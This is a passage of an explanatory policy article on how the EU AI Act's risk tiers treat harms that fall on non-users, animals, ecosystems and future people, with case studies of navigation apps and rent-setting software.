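# How risk-tiered AI regulation treats harm that is diffuse, delayed or borne by non-users

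## What is risk-tiered AI regulation, and who are the non-users?

Under risk-tiered AI regulation, legislators sort AI systems into tiers by how much harm they expect from them and put the heaviest duties on the most dangerous. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI across nearly all civilian sectors. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software or a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool.

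### Why legislators sort by risk

Much of the case for tiers is about cost. Before drafting the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, compared several ways of regulating AI, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. An organisation using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. Those sums are tolerable for software that screens loan applicants but hard to justify for a spam filter. Most respondents to the Commission's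 public consultation also preferred a risk-based law to blanket rules. The final Act keeps this reasoning in its preamble, where *Recital 26* (European Commission's copy) ties the rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks.

Someone injured by a faulty product can usually sue afterwards, but AI harms fit lawsuits badly, as Kaminski (2023) explains in *The Developing Law of AI*. They tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause. The injured face a collective action problem because each has too little at stake to act alone, and some of the harms are still only risks of future injury. Environmental harms are similar, and Kaminski thinks this is part of why regulators turned to risk regulation, which aims to reduce harm across a population before it happens, often through rules administered by an expert agency. This approach assumes that the technology will be used and tries to make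 it safer. Kaminski thinks it works poorly for harms that are hard to measure.

### The four tiers, and how a system enters one

Most accounts of the Act describe four tiers, and *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the duties for each. Systems of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that decides who gets credit, may go on the market only after a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties, which require that people know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry no particular duties.

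In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha (2025) counts five tiers because general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have their own duties. The usual pyramid of risk tiers leaves these models out. The opening summary of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already had safety rules.

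The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. EU product-safety law uses almost the same definition, which *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), quotes from the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023. The formula does not specify who suffers the harm, how many people share it or when it arrives. The Act also does not define harm, although participants in the Commission's consultation had asked for a definition. The term is not among the 70 definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments.

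The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, would have defined "significant risk" partly by how long the effects last and whether they reach one individual, many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 contains no such definition. Breadth and duration may still count in practice, since "severity" can be read to include them, but the Act's definition of risk does not require anyone to consider them.

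A system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, not on a calculated probability and severity of harm. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave the provider to assess the tier, under the supervision of national authorities. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the marketing promotes those uses.

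The same software can therefore fall into different tiers, depending on whether it drafts birthday messages or ranks job applicants. The more important consequence here is that a description of a system's purpose need not mention its side effects. For example, a provider could fully and honestly describe a route planner's purpose as getting drivers home sooner, without mentioning the traffic it sends down a quiet residential street.

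### Users and non-users

A user is anyone who chooses to operate an AI system. That includes deployers, and it also includes a teenager with a chatbot at home. The others whom a system may affect are non-users, and they fall into four groups:

- Decision subjects are people about whom a system makes or supports a decision, such as job applicants or people asking for a loan.
- Bystanders are living people whom a system affects although they neither use it nor are the subject of its decisions. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a self-driving car is one.
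- Animals and ecosystems include the fish that a trawler finds with AI-assisted sonar, and the seabed under the net.
- Future people are those born after the use in question, who live with whatever it leaves behind.

For people now alive, these are roles, and anyone can move between them. A recruiter who ranks candidates with an AI tool is a user, but becomes a decision subject when a lender uses AI to assess their mortgage application. The groups also differ in what they can do about a harm. A rejected applicant may suspect the software and complain, and an injured pedestrian knows about the accident. Fish and people not yet born can't complain, so they depend on someone else to raise the matter.

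The Act has no defined term for any of these groups. Yesiltuna (2026) records that some amendments proposed in Parliament would have defined "end recipient", "AI subject" and "affected person". Parliament's environment and health committee gave the example of medicine, where the doctor operates the system and the patient receives the result. None of these terms reached the Act's final list of definitions. The Act does define "subject", but only as a person who takes part in a real-world test of an AI system. The omission dates from the 2021 draft, which, as Smuha notes, placed obligations on providers and deployers but gave no rights to the people subjected to AI systems.

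The tiers also protect non-users, and hiring software is the clearest example. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance describes a high-risk tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives a recruiter a ranking, perhaps a list of the top five candidates. The vendor is the tool's provider and the employer is its deployer. The applicant doesn't operate the tool and may not know it exists, but it is high-risk because of how it could affect applicants. The Commission is concerned that the ranking could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities, and the preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Recital 57*, cites the effect of such systems on people's career prospects and livelihoods.

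A second tool in the same guidance also reads a CV and a job description, but it suggests changes that would improve the applicant's chance of an interview. The Commission places it outside the recruitment category because the candidate starts and controls it and only the candidate sees the advice. The two tools use nearly the same inputs but differ in who operates them and whose prospects the output decides. The category also covers systems that affect people who never come into contact with the employer. For example, a system that chooses which social media users will see a job advertisement is high-risk, since people cannot apply for a vacancy they have not heard of.

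How well the tier protects applicants and workers is disputed. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher writing on AI at work, argues that a framework modelled on product safety does not adequately address the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The decision subject is also only one of the hiring tool's non-users. The applicant's children, who would have lived on the wage, are bystanders. The tool's servers use electricity, and where that electricity comes from burning gas, the emissions affect ecosystems and people not yet born. A single hiring tool's share of those emissions is minute, and it would be odd to call the tool high-risk because of it. But the recital justifies the tier by the effect on the people the employer assesses, so a system that assessed nobody and harmed only the other groups would need a different justification for being placed in the upper tiers.

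### Diffuse, delayed and external harm

Three properties can make a harm awkward for the law, and discussions of AI often run them together. They are separate.

A diffuse harm is one spread so widely that each party's share is small. If a bank overcharges ten million customers by one cent each, it takes €100,000 and no customer has a reason to complain. The loss is immediate, and it falls on the bank's own customers.

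A delayed harm appears long after the use that caused it. A smoker who develops lung cancer after thirty years suffers a delayed harm, but it is not diffuse, and it falls on the user.

An external harm, or externality, is harm to someone outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a household hires a removal van and the van knocks down the neighbour's wall. The neighbour had no part in the hire but bears the whole loss immediately.

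| Harm | Diffuse | Delayed | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cent overcharge to ten million bank customers | Yes | No | No |
| Lung cancer in a long-term smoker | No | Yes | No |
| Removal van hits the neighbour's wall | No | No | Yes |
| Hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant | No | No | Yes |
| Noise from one aircraft crossing a city | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide from one car journey | Yes | Yes | Yes |

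The wrongful rejection is external because the sale of the tool was between the vendor and the employer. So a harm can be external and still sit squarely inside a high-risk category, and being external cannot by itself be what puts a harm out of reach. (External harm and harm to non-users are also not quite the same thing. A patient at a private clinic does not operate the diagnostic software, but is a paying party to the treatment.)

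Diffusion and delay look more troublesome. They closely match features that Kaminski lists as reasons for regulating AI in advance. Small individual stakes produce the collective action problem, and a long delay makes causes hard to trace and leaves people with only a risk to show a court that would want an injury. If those features helped to justify risk regulation, it is fair to expect risk regulation to deal with them. The Act's definition of risk allows this but does not require it. An assessor could add up a harm over everyone it affects and every year it lasts and rate its severity as high, or consider only the worst outcome for any one person this year and rate it as low.

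### The question, and the trouble with the word "user"

The question is whether sorting AI systems into tiers, mostly by purpose, misses those that harm third parties, animals, ecosystems or future people. The word "user" can mislead readers of the documents because its legal meaning has changed.

In the European Commission's 2021 draft, a "user" was any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The term is now "deployer", with almost the same definition. A teenager using a chatbot privately was therefore not a "user", and the "user obligations" in commentary from those years are duties of employers, banks and police forces. One of the draft's criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list was how vulnerable the harmed persons are "in relation to the user", which makes sense only if the user is the stronger party. But the draft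 also used the word in its everyday sense, as when its introduction refers to giving "people and other users" confidence in AI.

Parliament's amendments replaced "user" with "deployer". According to Yesiltuna, the recorded justification was that the AI community speaks of deployers and that "user" would clash with other laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Yesiltuna points out that the GDPR does not define "user" and mentions it only three times, all in the preamble, though several product-safety laws do use the term. In *User accounts*, Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024) compared the Act's user or deployer with the user studied in human–computer interaction research. They found that the two do not match and concluded that the legal concept mostly leaves citizens out.

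The everyday meaning of "user" is the right one for the question about non-users. Under the 2021 meaning, the teenager would be a non-user, and the notice that a chatbot is a machine would count as protection for non-users, even though the person reading it is using the chatbot.

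## Whose harm counts when the EU AI Act puts a system in a tier?

A provider finds a system's tier by checking it against parts of the AI Act in a fixed order. The provider starts with the banned practices, then checks the rules for AI in regulated products, and then Annex III, which lists high-risk areas and uses. The last step is an exemption that can remove a listed system from the high-risk tier. The harms that count at each step are harms to people, usually to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

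### Banned practices and regulated products

The European Commission lists nine banned practices, which it regards as clear threats to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. Some of the bans in this top tier protect people who never use the system. Scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database affects anyone with a photo online, and live facial recognition by the police scans anyone who walks past the camera. The newest ban, on "nudification" apps, protects the person in the picture. None of the nine bans concerns damage to animals, habitats or later generations.

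Under Article 6(1), an AI system linked to a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a conformity assessment by a third party. AI that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone is a plausible example. The rule protects visitors to the building even though they didn't choose the lift, because a dangerous product can hurt anyone near it.

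A safety component is a part that serves a safety function, or one whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The definition leaves out the environment. A control system whose failure would poison a lake could still qualify if people drink from the lake. If the failure would kill only fish, whether the system qualifies might depend on whether the fish are someone's property.

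Cars and aircraft are covered in a separate part of Annex I because they have their own safety regimes, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI inside them. A pedestrian in front of a self-driving car therefore depends mostly on vehicle safety law for protection.

### Who is at risk in each Annex III area

A system can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. The table summarizes the eight areas from *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and adds who could be harmed in each.

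| Area | What the systems do | Who bears the harm | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits, read their emotions | People in front of the camera or sensor | Decision subjects and passers-by |
| Critical infrastructure | Keep digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity safe | Anyone who relies on the service or is nearby when it fails | Mostly bystanders |
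| Education | Decide admissions, mark work, place students, watch for cheating | Pupils and students | Decision subjects |
| Employment | Target job adverts, filter applicants, manage and monitor staff | Applicants and workers | Decision subjects |
| Essential services | Assess benefit claims, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, emergency calls | Claimants, borrowers, insurance customers, patients | Decision subjects |
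| Law enforcement | Assess suspects, possible victims and evidence | Suspects, defendants, possible victims | Decision subjects |
| Migration and borders | Assess travellers and applications, identify people | Migrants, asylum seekers, other travellers | Decision subjects |
| Justice and democracy | Help judges apply the law; influence how people vote | Parties to a case; voters | Decision subjects; voters may be users or bystanders |

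Annex III is largely a list of situations in which an institution uses software to judge a person. In 23 of its 25 uses, the system identifies, assesses or watches particular people, or helps someone reach a decision about them. The other two are safety components in infrastructure and systems that influence votes. Some of the 23 fit this description only loosely. For example, a camera that searches a crowd for one face scans many people about whom nobody will decide anything.

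A wrong risk rating can also harm people other than the person being rated. If software that predicts reoffending wrongly rates a violent man as harmless, he may go on to attack someone. The Act's drafters were concerned with the opposite error, in which the software rates a harmless person as dangerous. The Commission's 2021 preamble, which the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion* (2021) reproduces, justified the policing entries by the imbalance of power between police and public and by the danger of surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. Future victims benefit if the Act's accuracy requirement improves the software, but the risk to them was not the reason it was listed as high-risk.

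The infrastructure entry is the only one written around harm to a population. The reason given in the 2021 preamble was that a failure could endanger life and health "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary social and economic life. However, the entry covers only safety components, and in 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of that term. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, excludes systems that serve only non-safety aims such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the amendment's preamble, the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than a risk-based approach could justify.

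Suppose a water company uses AI to run its pumps when electricity is cheap, and the schedule draws so much water from a river each August that the trout die. If a fault in the software would put nobody in danger, the system stays outside the high-risk tier. The trout die because the software works as intended, and the exclusion covers systems with that kind of purpose. The system may well have been outside the tier before 2026, but the amendment removes most of the doubt.

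### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A listed system is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to "the health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons". The exemption covers only systems that do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, documents its reasons before putting the system on the market, and registers it in an EU database.

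Environmental effects do not count in that judgement. Software that sorts benefit claims into folders could run on a model that uses a great deal of electricity and still qualify for the exemption. A provider's assessment can take a listed system out of the tier, but no assessment can bring an unlisted system in, however serious the harm it finds.

### Can Article 7 add a diffuse or an ecological harm?

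Article 7 lets the Commission add unlisted uses to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects within three months. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a threat to health and safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from systems already listed. To compare the threats, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces in full.

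Take the route planner that sends traffic down a quiet residential street. Annex III's infrastructure area includes road traffic, so the Commission might argue that a navigation app belongs there, although an app on drivers' phones is an awkward fit for the "management and operation" of roads. Noise and exhaust fumes damage health, so the harm is of the right kind. Several criteria then work in the residents' favour:

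- The Commission must consider how widely people use the system and whether it can affect many of them.
- It must consider whether the people at risk can opt out of the outcome, and residents can't opt out of the traffic outside.
- It must consider whether the outcome is reversible. The app's provider could change the routes overnight, but under the Act an outcome that harms health does not count as easily reversible.

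Other criteria count against the residents. The intensity of the harm to each resident is low. The Commission considers past harm as shown by evidence such as reports or documented allegations, and people who don't know why the traffic has arrived are unlikely to file any. It must also consider whether those at risk are weak in relation to the deployer, but a private motorist is not a deployer under the Act, so for most of the cars there is no deployer to compare the residents with. It also considers the benefits to drivers and any protection that existing EU law gives.

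A diffuse harm to health could therefore qualify, on a generous reading. The main difficulty is comparing it with the harms from systems already on the list. Article 7, like the Act's definition of risk, does not specify whether to add up small losses, so the Commission has no rule for weighing ten thousand people who sleep slightly worse against one person who wrongly loses a benefit.

The trawler with AI-assisted sonar is a much weaker case. It fails the first condition because Annex III has no area for fishing, farming, forestry or mining. It also fails the second, because depleted fish stocks and a scraped seabed are not in themselves harms to human health, safety or rights. The criteria on the extent of harm, dependence and vulnerability all refer to "persons". The reversibility criterion would suit the case, since a seabed can take decades to recover, but the strict rule about irreversible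 outcomes covers only health, safety and fundamental rights.

The benefits criterion is broader. The Commission must consider a system's benefits to "individuals, groups, or society at large", which would include cheaper fish. An assessment of the sonar would therefore count all of society's gains, but would count damage to the sea only where it harmed people.

One legal argument for reading the environment into Article 7 of the Act rests on Article 37 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which calls for a high level of environmental protection. The Act's preamble treats this as a fundamental right to consider when judging how severe a harm is. Article 6(3) of the Act refers to the rights "of natural persons", but Article 7 refers to fundamental rights without that qualification. The Future of Life Institute's annotation to the term covers Charter Articles 1 to 54, including Article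 37, but it has no legal force. However, Article 37 directs the EU to build environmental protection into its policies and does not give any individual a claim. Even if the Commission accepted the argument, the trawler would still fall outside the areas the Act lists. The argument could matter for water and energy systems, which fall within a listed area.

Neither the eleven criteria nor the definition of risk refers to when a harm occurs, so the Commission need not consider damage that would appear in 2060. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add an area for fishing or farming to Annex III. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas.

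### Where the environment does appear

Article 1 gives the Act's purpose as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Few operative rules follow from this, and most are non-binding. Under Article 95 the EU's AI Office and the member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover a system's environmental impact and energy-efficient design. Under Article 40 the Commission must request standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume.

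Those standards are late. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by 21 October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems existed, on quality management. A standard on resource use would in any case cover what a system consumes, not the effects of using it, such as the fish caught with an energy-efficient fish-finder.

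The strictest rule that mentions the environment is the duty to report serious incidents. *Article 73* (Future of Life Institute) requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases. Such incidents include "serious harm to property or the environment". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains this phrase using the EU directives on environmental liability and environmental crime. Under the guidance, a provider should consider the environment's original condition, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. Its examples of such harm are contamination and the disruption of natural ecosystems.

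These are sensible tests for ecological harm, and they deal with duration much better than Article 7 does. But they apply only to systems already classed as high-risk for some other reason. If a malfunction in the trawler's sonar led to the destruction of a spawning ground, Article 73 would not require its provider to report it, because the sonar is not high-risk. The provider of CV-sorting software, which is high-risk, would have to report the same damage within 15 days if its product caused it.

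The draft also defines an incident narrowly, as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Its examples are misclassifications, sudden losses of accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The water company's pump scheduler falls outside this definition because it performs as planned while the trout die. Harm must also be causally linked to the incident to be reportable, which the Commission takes to mean that the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without the incident. Indirect causes count, so a wrong scan that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment qualifies. But when many systems each add a little to the same damage, removing any one of them might not have prevented it.

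Some providers of high-risk systems do not have to report environmental harm under Article 73. Providers of AI in medical devices, and providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, must report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the article. Other laws may require them to report the same event through a different system.

The guidance lists environmental protection among the "collective interests" that a widespread infringement can harm, and a widespread infringement shortens the reporting deadline to two days. But the shorter deadline applies only if the event breaks an EU law, reaches across several member states and qualifies as a serious incident.

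### The environment amendments of 2021 to 2023

In December 2021 Susana Solís Pérez, the member of the European Parliament drafting the environment committee's opinion on the AI Act, wrote that the bill did not protect the environment sufficiently. She proposed inserting "the environment" beside health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the text. She expected this to make every system with major negative effects on the environment high-risk.

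In the same European Parliament draft, Solís Pérez also cited an estimate that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030, and praised software that identifies endangered species. Her amendments included a principle of doing no significant harm, taken from EU rules on sustainable investment, and the addition of disaster-control systems to critical infrastructure. Another would have changed the preamble's account of harm to cover damage that was "individual, societal or environmental" and "present or future", so the text would have explicitly included delayed harm.

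The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023) analysed the text in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*, for a research project that the German Environment Agency funded, and found environmental duties at many points. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable environmental risks, build in logging of energy use and warn customers about misuse that could damage the environment. A general principle of "social and environmental well-being" would have applied to all AI systems, though without binding requirements.

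The text made more limited changes to classification. Gailhofer and colleagues point out that significant environmental risk was a ground for the high-risk tier only in critical infrastructure, although accounts of the text sometimes imply that it was a general one. They also note that the lists of high-risk uses barely changed. Providers would therefore have had to study environmental risks mainly in systems that were high-risk for other reasons. A recruitment tool would have had to log its electricity use, while a farm system that over-applied nitrogen fertiliser would have had no such duty.

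Parliament's version of Article 7 was probably the more important change. It would have let the Commission add new areas as well as new uses, and environmental harm would have been a sufficient reason. The Commission could then have added an area for fishing without new legislation.

Little of this survived the negotiations with the Council, which ended in December 2023. Article 6 no longer has an environmental ground, even for infrastructure. Article 7 again confines the Commission to the existing areas and omits environmental harm. The requirements for high-risk systems no longer include duties to assess environmental risk and log energy use, and the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out no longer has an environmental part.

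Parliament had also wanted national authorities to be able to investigate a system outside the high-risk tier, and have it withdrawn if necessary, when its environmental effects were out of proportion to its purpose. The equivalent power in the final Act, Article 79, covers risks to the health, safety or fundamental rights of persons. Leaving out the environmental power may be the loss that matters most in practice, because authorities could have used it without anyone foreseeing the harm and listing it.

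The Commission's 2021 draft already included the voluntary codes and the part of the incident definition that covers environmental harm. For high-risk systems, two years of amendments added only the phrase in Article 1 and the request for standards on resource use. The final rules on classification are close to those in the draft.

### Why the list is closed

A closed list has advantages. A company can check whether its product is listed before spending money to build it, and an authority doesn't have to prove how severe a harm is when nobody can measure it well. The Commission also wrote in the 2021 preamble that limiting the tier to systems with a significant harmful impact on health, safety and fundamental rights would minimize restrictions on international trade.

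The Act's legal basis reinforces this emphasis. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states. Accordingly, the first recital of the 2021 draft said the Act's purpose was to improve the internal market. It put protection of health, safety and rights second and didn't mention the environment.

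But this legal basis does not force the EU to leave the environment out. Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of environmental protection in its internal-market proposals, and the EU adopted REACH, its main law on chemicals, under that article's predecessor. The legal basis helps explain the omission, but the choice was political. Gailhofer and colleagues suspect that even Parliament held back on the scope of the high-risk tier to avoid looking hostile to innovation.

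Legal certainty doesn't require the omission either. Gailhofer and colleagues suggest adding to the list AI that controls installations covered by the Seveso Directive, which deals with major industrial accidents, or by the Industrial Emissions Directive. They would also add AI that runs water treatment and drinking-water plants. Operators already know whether those laws apply to them, so the list would stay closed and predictable. For a separate duty to publish environmental impacts, they suggest simple numerical triggers, such as a continuous power demand of 10 kilowatts or annual turnover of €100,000. These would be easy to check, but both look low, and a duty at that level would reach many small firms.

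Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, objects to the closed list on broader grounds in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act don't do so. The legislators fixed the categories in advance, with limited empirical evidence, whereas a genuinely risk-based law would assess the risk in context and weigh it against the benefits. A fixed list will therefore include some systems that do little damage and omit others that do a lot. The eleven criteria in Article 7 partly address his objection, since they include benefits and evidence of past harm, but the Commission applies them only when it revises the list, and no one applies them to individual systems.

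Ebers's criticism is strong where the harm is to people. An assessor who looked at the route planner in context, without first having to fit it into a listed area, might well conclude that it deserved some duties. But an assessor with complete freedom over the list who was told to consider only health, safety and fundamental rights would still pass the trawler's sonar. The Act restricts both where a harm may occur and what may suffer it, and removing the first restriction would leave the second in place.

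### What changed in 2026, and what is still in draft

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did more than move dates and redefine safety components. The other changes that bear on classification mostly lighten the load:

- A product that needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety no longer brings its AI into the high-risk tier. The drafters were thinking of radio interference, but the wording would also cover a product that needs outside testing only because of its effects on wildlife.
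- Machinery moved to the part of Annex I where sectoral law takes the lead. The Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, in the form of health and safety requirements.
- The Commission may relax the Act's duties for AI in certain products where sectoral laws protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well.
- A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption no longer has to include a summary of its reasons in the EU database. It must still write the assessment and hand it to an authority on request.
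- Some incident reports now go to the AI Office and not to national authorities, chiefly for systems built into very large online platforms and for systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model underneath.

The EU legislature reopened the Act two years after adopting it but did not revisit its treatment of the environment. The amendment left Article 7, Annex III and the incident definition unchanged, and its one change to Article 95 concerns the needs of smaller companies. Wherever the amendment describes the protection that a simplification must not weaken, it refers to health, safety and fundamental rights.

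Neither set of guidelines appears to be final as of early December 2026. The Act required the classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published its draft only on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The incident guidance was due by August 2025, but the Commission opened its consultation on that draft only in late September. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

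The delay matters less than it might because Article 73 covers few systems, if any, so far. The article has applied since August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. The draft section on environmental harm ends with an empty bracket for further examples, so the Commission can still add cases of slow or cumulative damage. But it can't use guidance to extend Article 73's duty to providers outside the high-risk tier. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

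## Which AI systems harm people, animals and places that never used them?

Navigation apps, rent-setting software, oil and gas tools, livestock monitors, chatbots and image generators can harm people, animals and places that never used them, though the evidence of harm ranges from solid to thin. The AI Act bans one use of image generators and leaves most of the other systems in its lower tiers.

### Navigation apps on residential streets

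Drivers use navigation apps to save time, but the traffic harms people who live on the streets that become shortcuts, and anyone walking or cycling there. An early report, the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015), described Google Maps and Waze steering commuters off congested freeways and through the hillside streets of Sherman Oaks. Three years later, the borough of Leonia, New Jersey, decided to keep out-of-town drivers off its streets. *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018) reported that some residents could not get out of their driveways.

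All of this can happen without a fault in the software. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) explains that the apps typically minimise one driver's travel time and ignore whether a residential street can absorb the traffic. They also often miss local details such as very steep hills and schools.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. For *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) screened 3,052 news articles and kept 90 that each described a separate incident. Congestion featured in 34 of them, heavy lorries on unsuitable roads in 21 and accidents in nine. In one incident, a student in New Jersey was late for class because queueing traffic had blocked in their parked car. This method can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often, because the researchers searched for bad news in English, and 79 of the 90 stories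 came from the UK or the US.

British figures show how easily traffic counts can mislead. Reid (2020) reported in *‘Rat-running’ increases on residential UK streets as experts blame satnav apps* that traffic on London's quiet C roads had doubled since 2008. The government later found that it had over-counted. Its figures had shown a 72% rise on London's smallest roads between 2009 and 2019, but a review found no increase on the capital's minor roads, according to The Independent's *Department for Transport data used for low-traffic schemes revised down*. The Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* cut the 2019 estimate for minor roads across Great Britain by 13.2%. One likely reason for the over-count was the choice of streets. Lightly used roads made up 44% of the sampled locations in 2009 but only 39% in 2019, according to the department's technical report, so some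 of the apparent growth may have come from counting cars on busier streets.

Simulations avoid that problem. In the largest recent one, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) modelled Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS records of real trips and routes from services including Google Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten points and ran each step ten times. When everyone followed an app in heavy traffic, cars used between 4% and 14% fewer stretches of road, depending on the city and the service, but the traffic moved mostly towards main roads. In Florence, highways and major arteries carried 18% of emissions when nobody used an app and 36% when everybody did.

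Leonia's residents complained of the opposite, but the simulation was very unlikely to reproduce what they described. Cornacchia and colleagues could not include Waze. They also asked the services for routes based on typical traffic, which left out accidents and roadworks, and apps probably send drivers down side streets most often when something has blocked the main road.

The apps also have benefits. The same paper cites a simulation by Google Maps in Salt Lake City in which travel times were 6.5% shorter and carbon dioxide emissions 1.7% lower. In the Italian study, Google's and TomTom's routes cut emissions in Milan by about a fifth when traffic was heavy and all drivers followed them, although Bing's raised emissions by 9% in Rome.

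A navigation app falls in the Act's minimal-risk tier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes a higher classification less likely by narrowing the definition of a safety component. Residents therefore have to rely on their local council to manage the traffic. Newtown studied its traffic for about a year, then made a cut-through called Hall Lane one-way. Communications of the ACM reports that the change has helped so far and has not yet caused problems on the small streets nearby.

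### Rent-setting software

Landlords use revenue-management software to decide what to charge for each flat. The best-known vendor is RealPage, a Texas company. Tenants pay the resulting rents and have no say in the choice of software. Tenants of landlords who don't use it may pay more too, because those landlords can raise rents when nearby buildings become more expensive.

A landlord who raises the rent normally risks an empty flat. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the company had reduced this risk by collecting nonpublic data from competing landlords and using it to advise all of them. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said this let landlords compete less and raise prices.

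Economists have tried to measure how pricing software affects rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified which US apartment buildings had adopted the software and compared their rents and occupancy with those of other buildings. The rents were more consistent with landlords coordinating than with each landlord maximising their own profit, and they estimated the extra markup at about $25 a month per flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, built on this work and estimated an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion across the country in 2023.

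The gap between $25 and $70 shows how much the estimate depends on the model. Large managers in growing cities also adopt the software more often, and rents there might have risen anyway. The software has a legitimate benefit too, since Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters responded faster to the market and cut rents more readily in a downturn. Even so, $70 a month is $840 a year, which is enough for a tenant to mind, but tenants don't see the rent that the landlord would otherwise have charged.

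The antitrust cases have not produced a ruling on how much the software raised rents. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025), and a judge approved the settlement the following May (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents and stop training its models on active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, these terms last seven years but can end after four. The landlord LivCor also settled, and the *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) contains no finding or admission of liability. In a separate class action, Greystar and other landlords agreed in 2025 to pay tenants more than $141 million.

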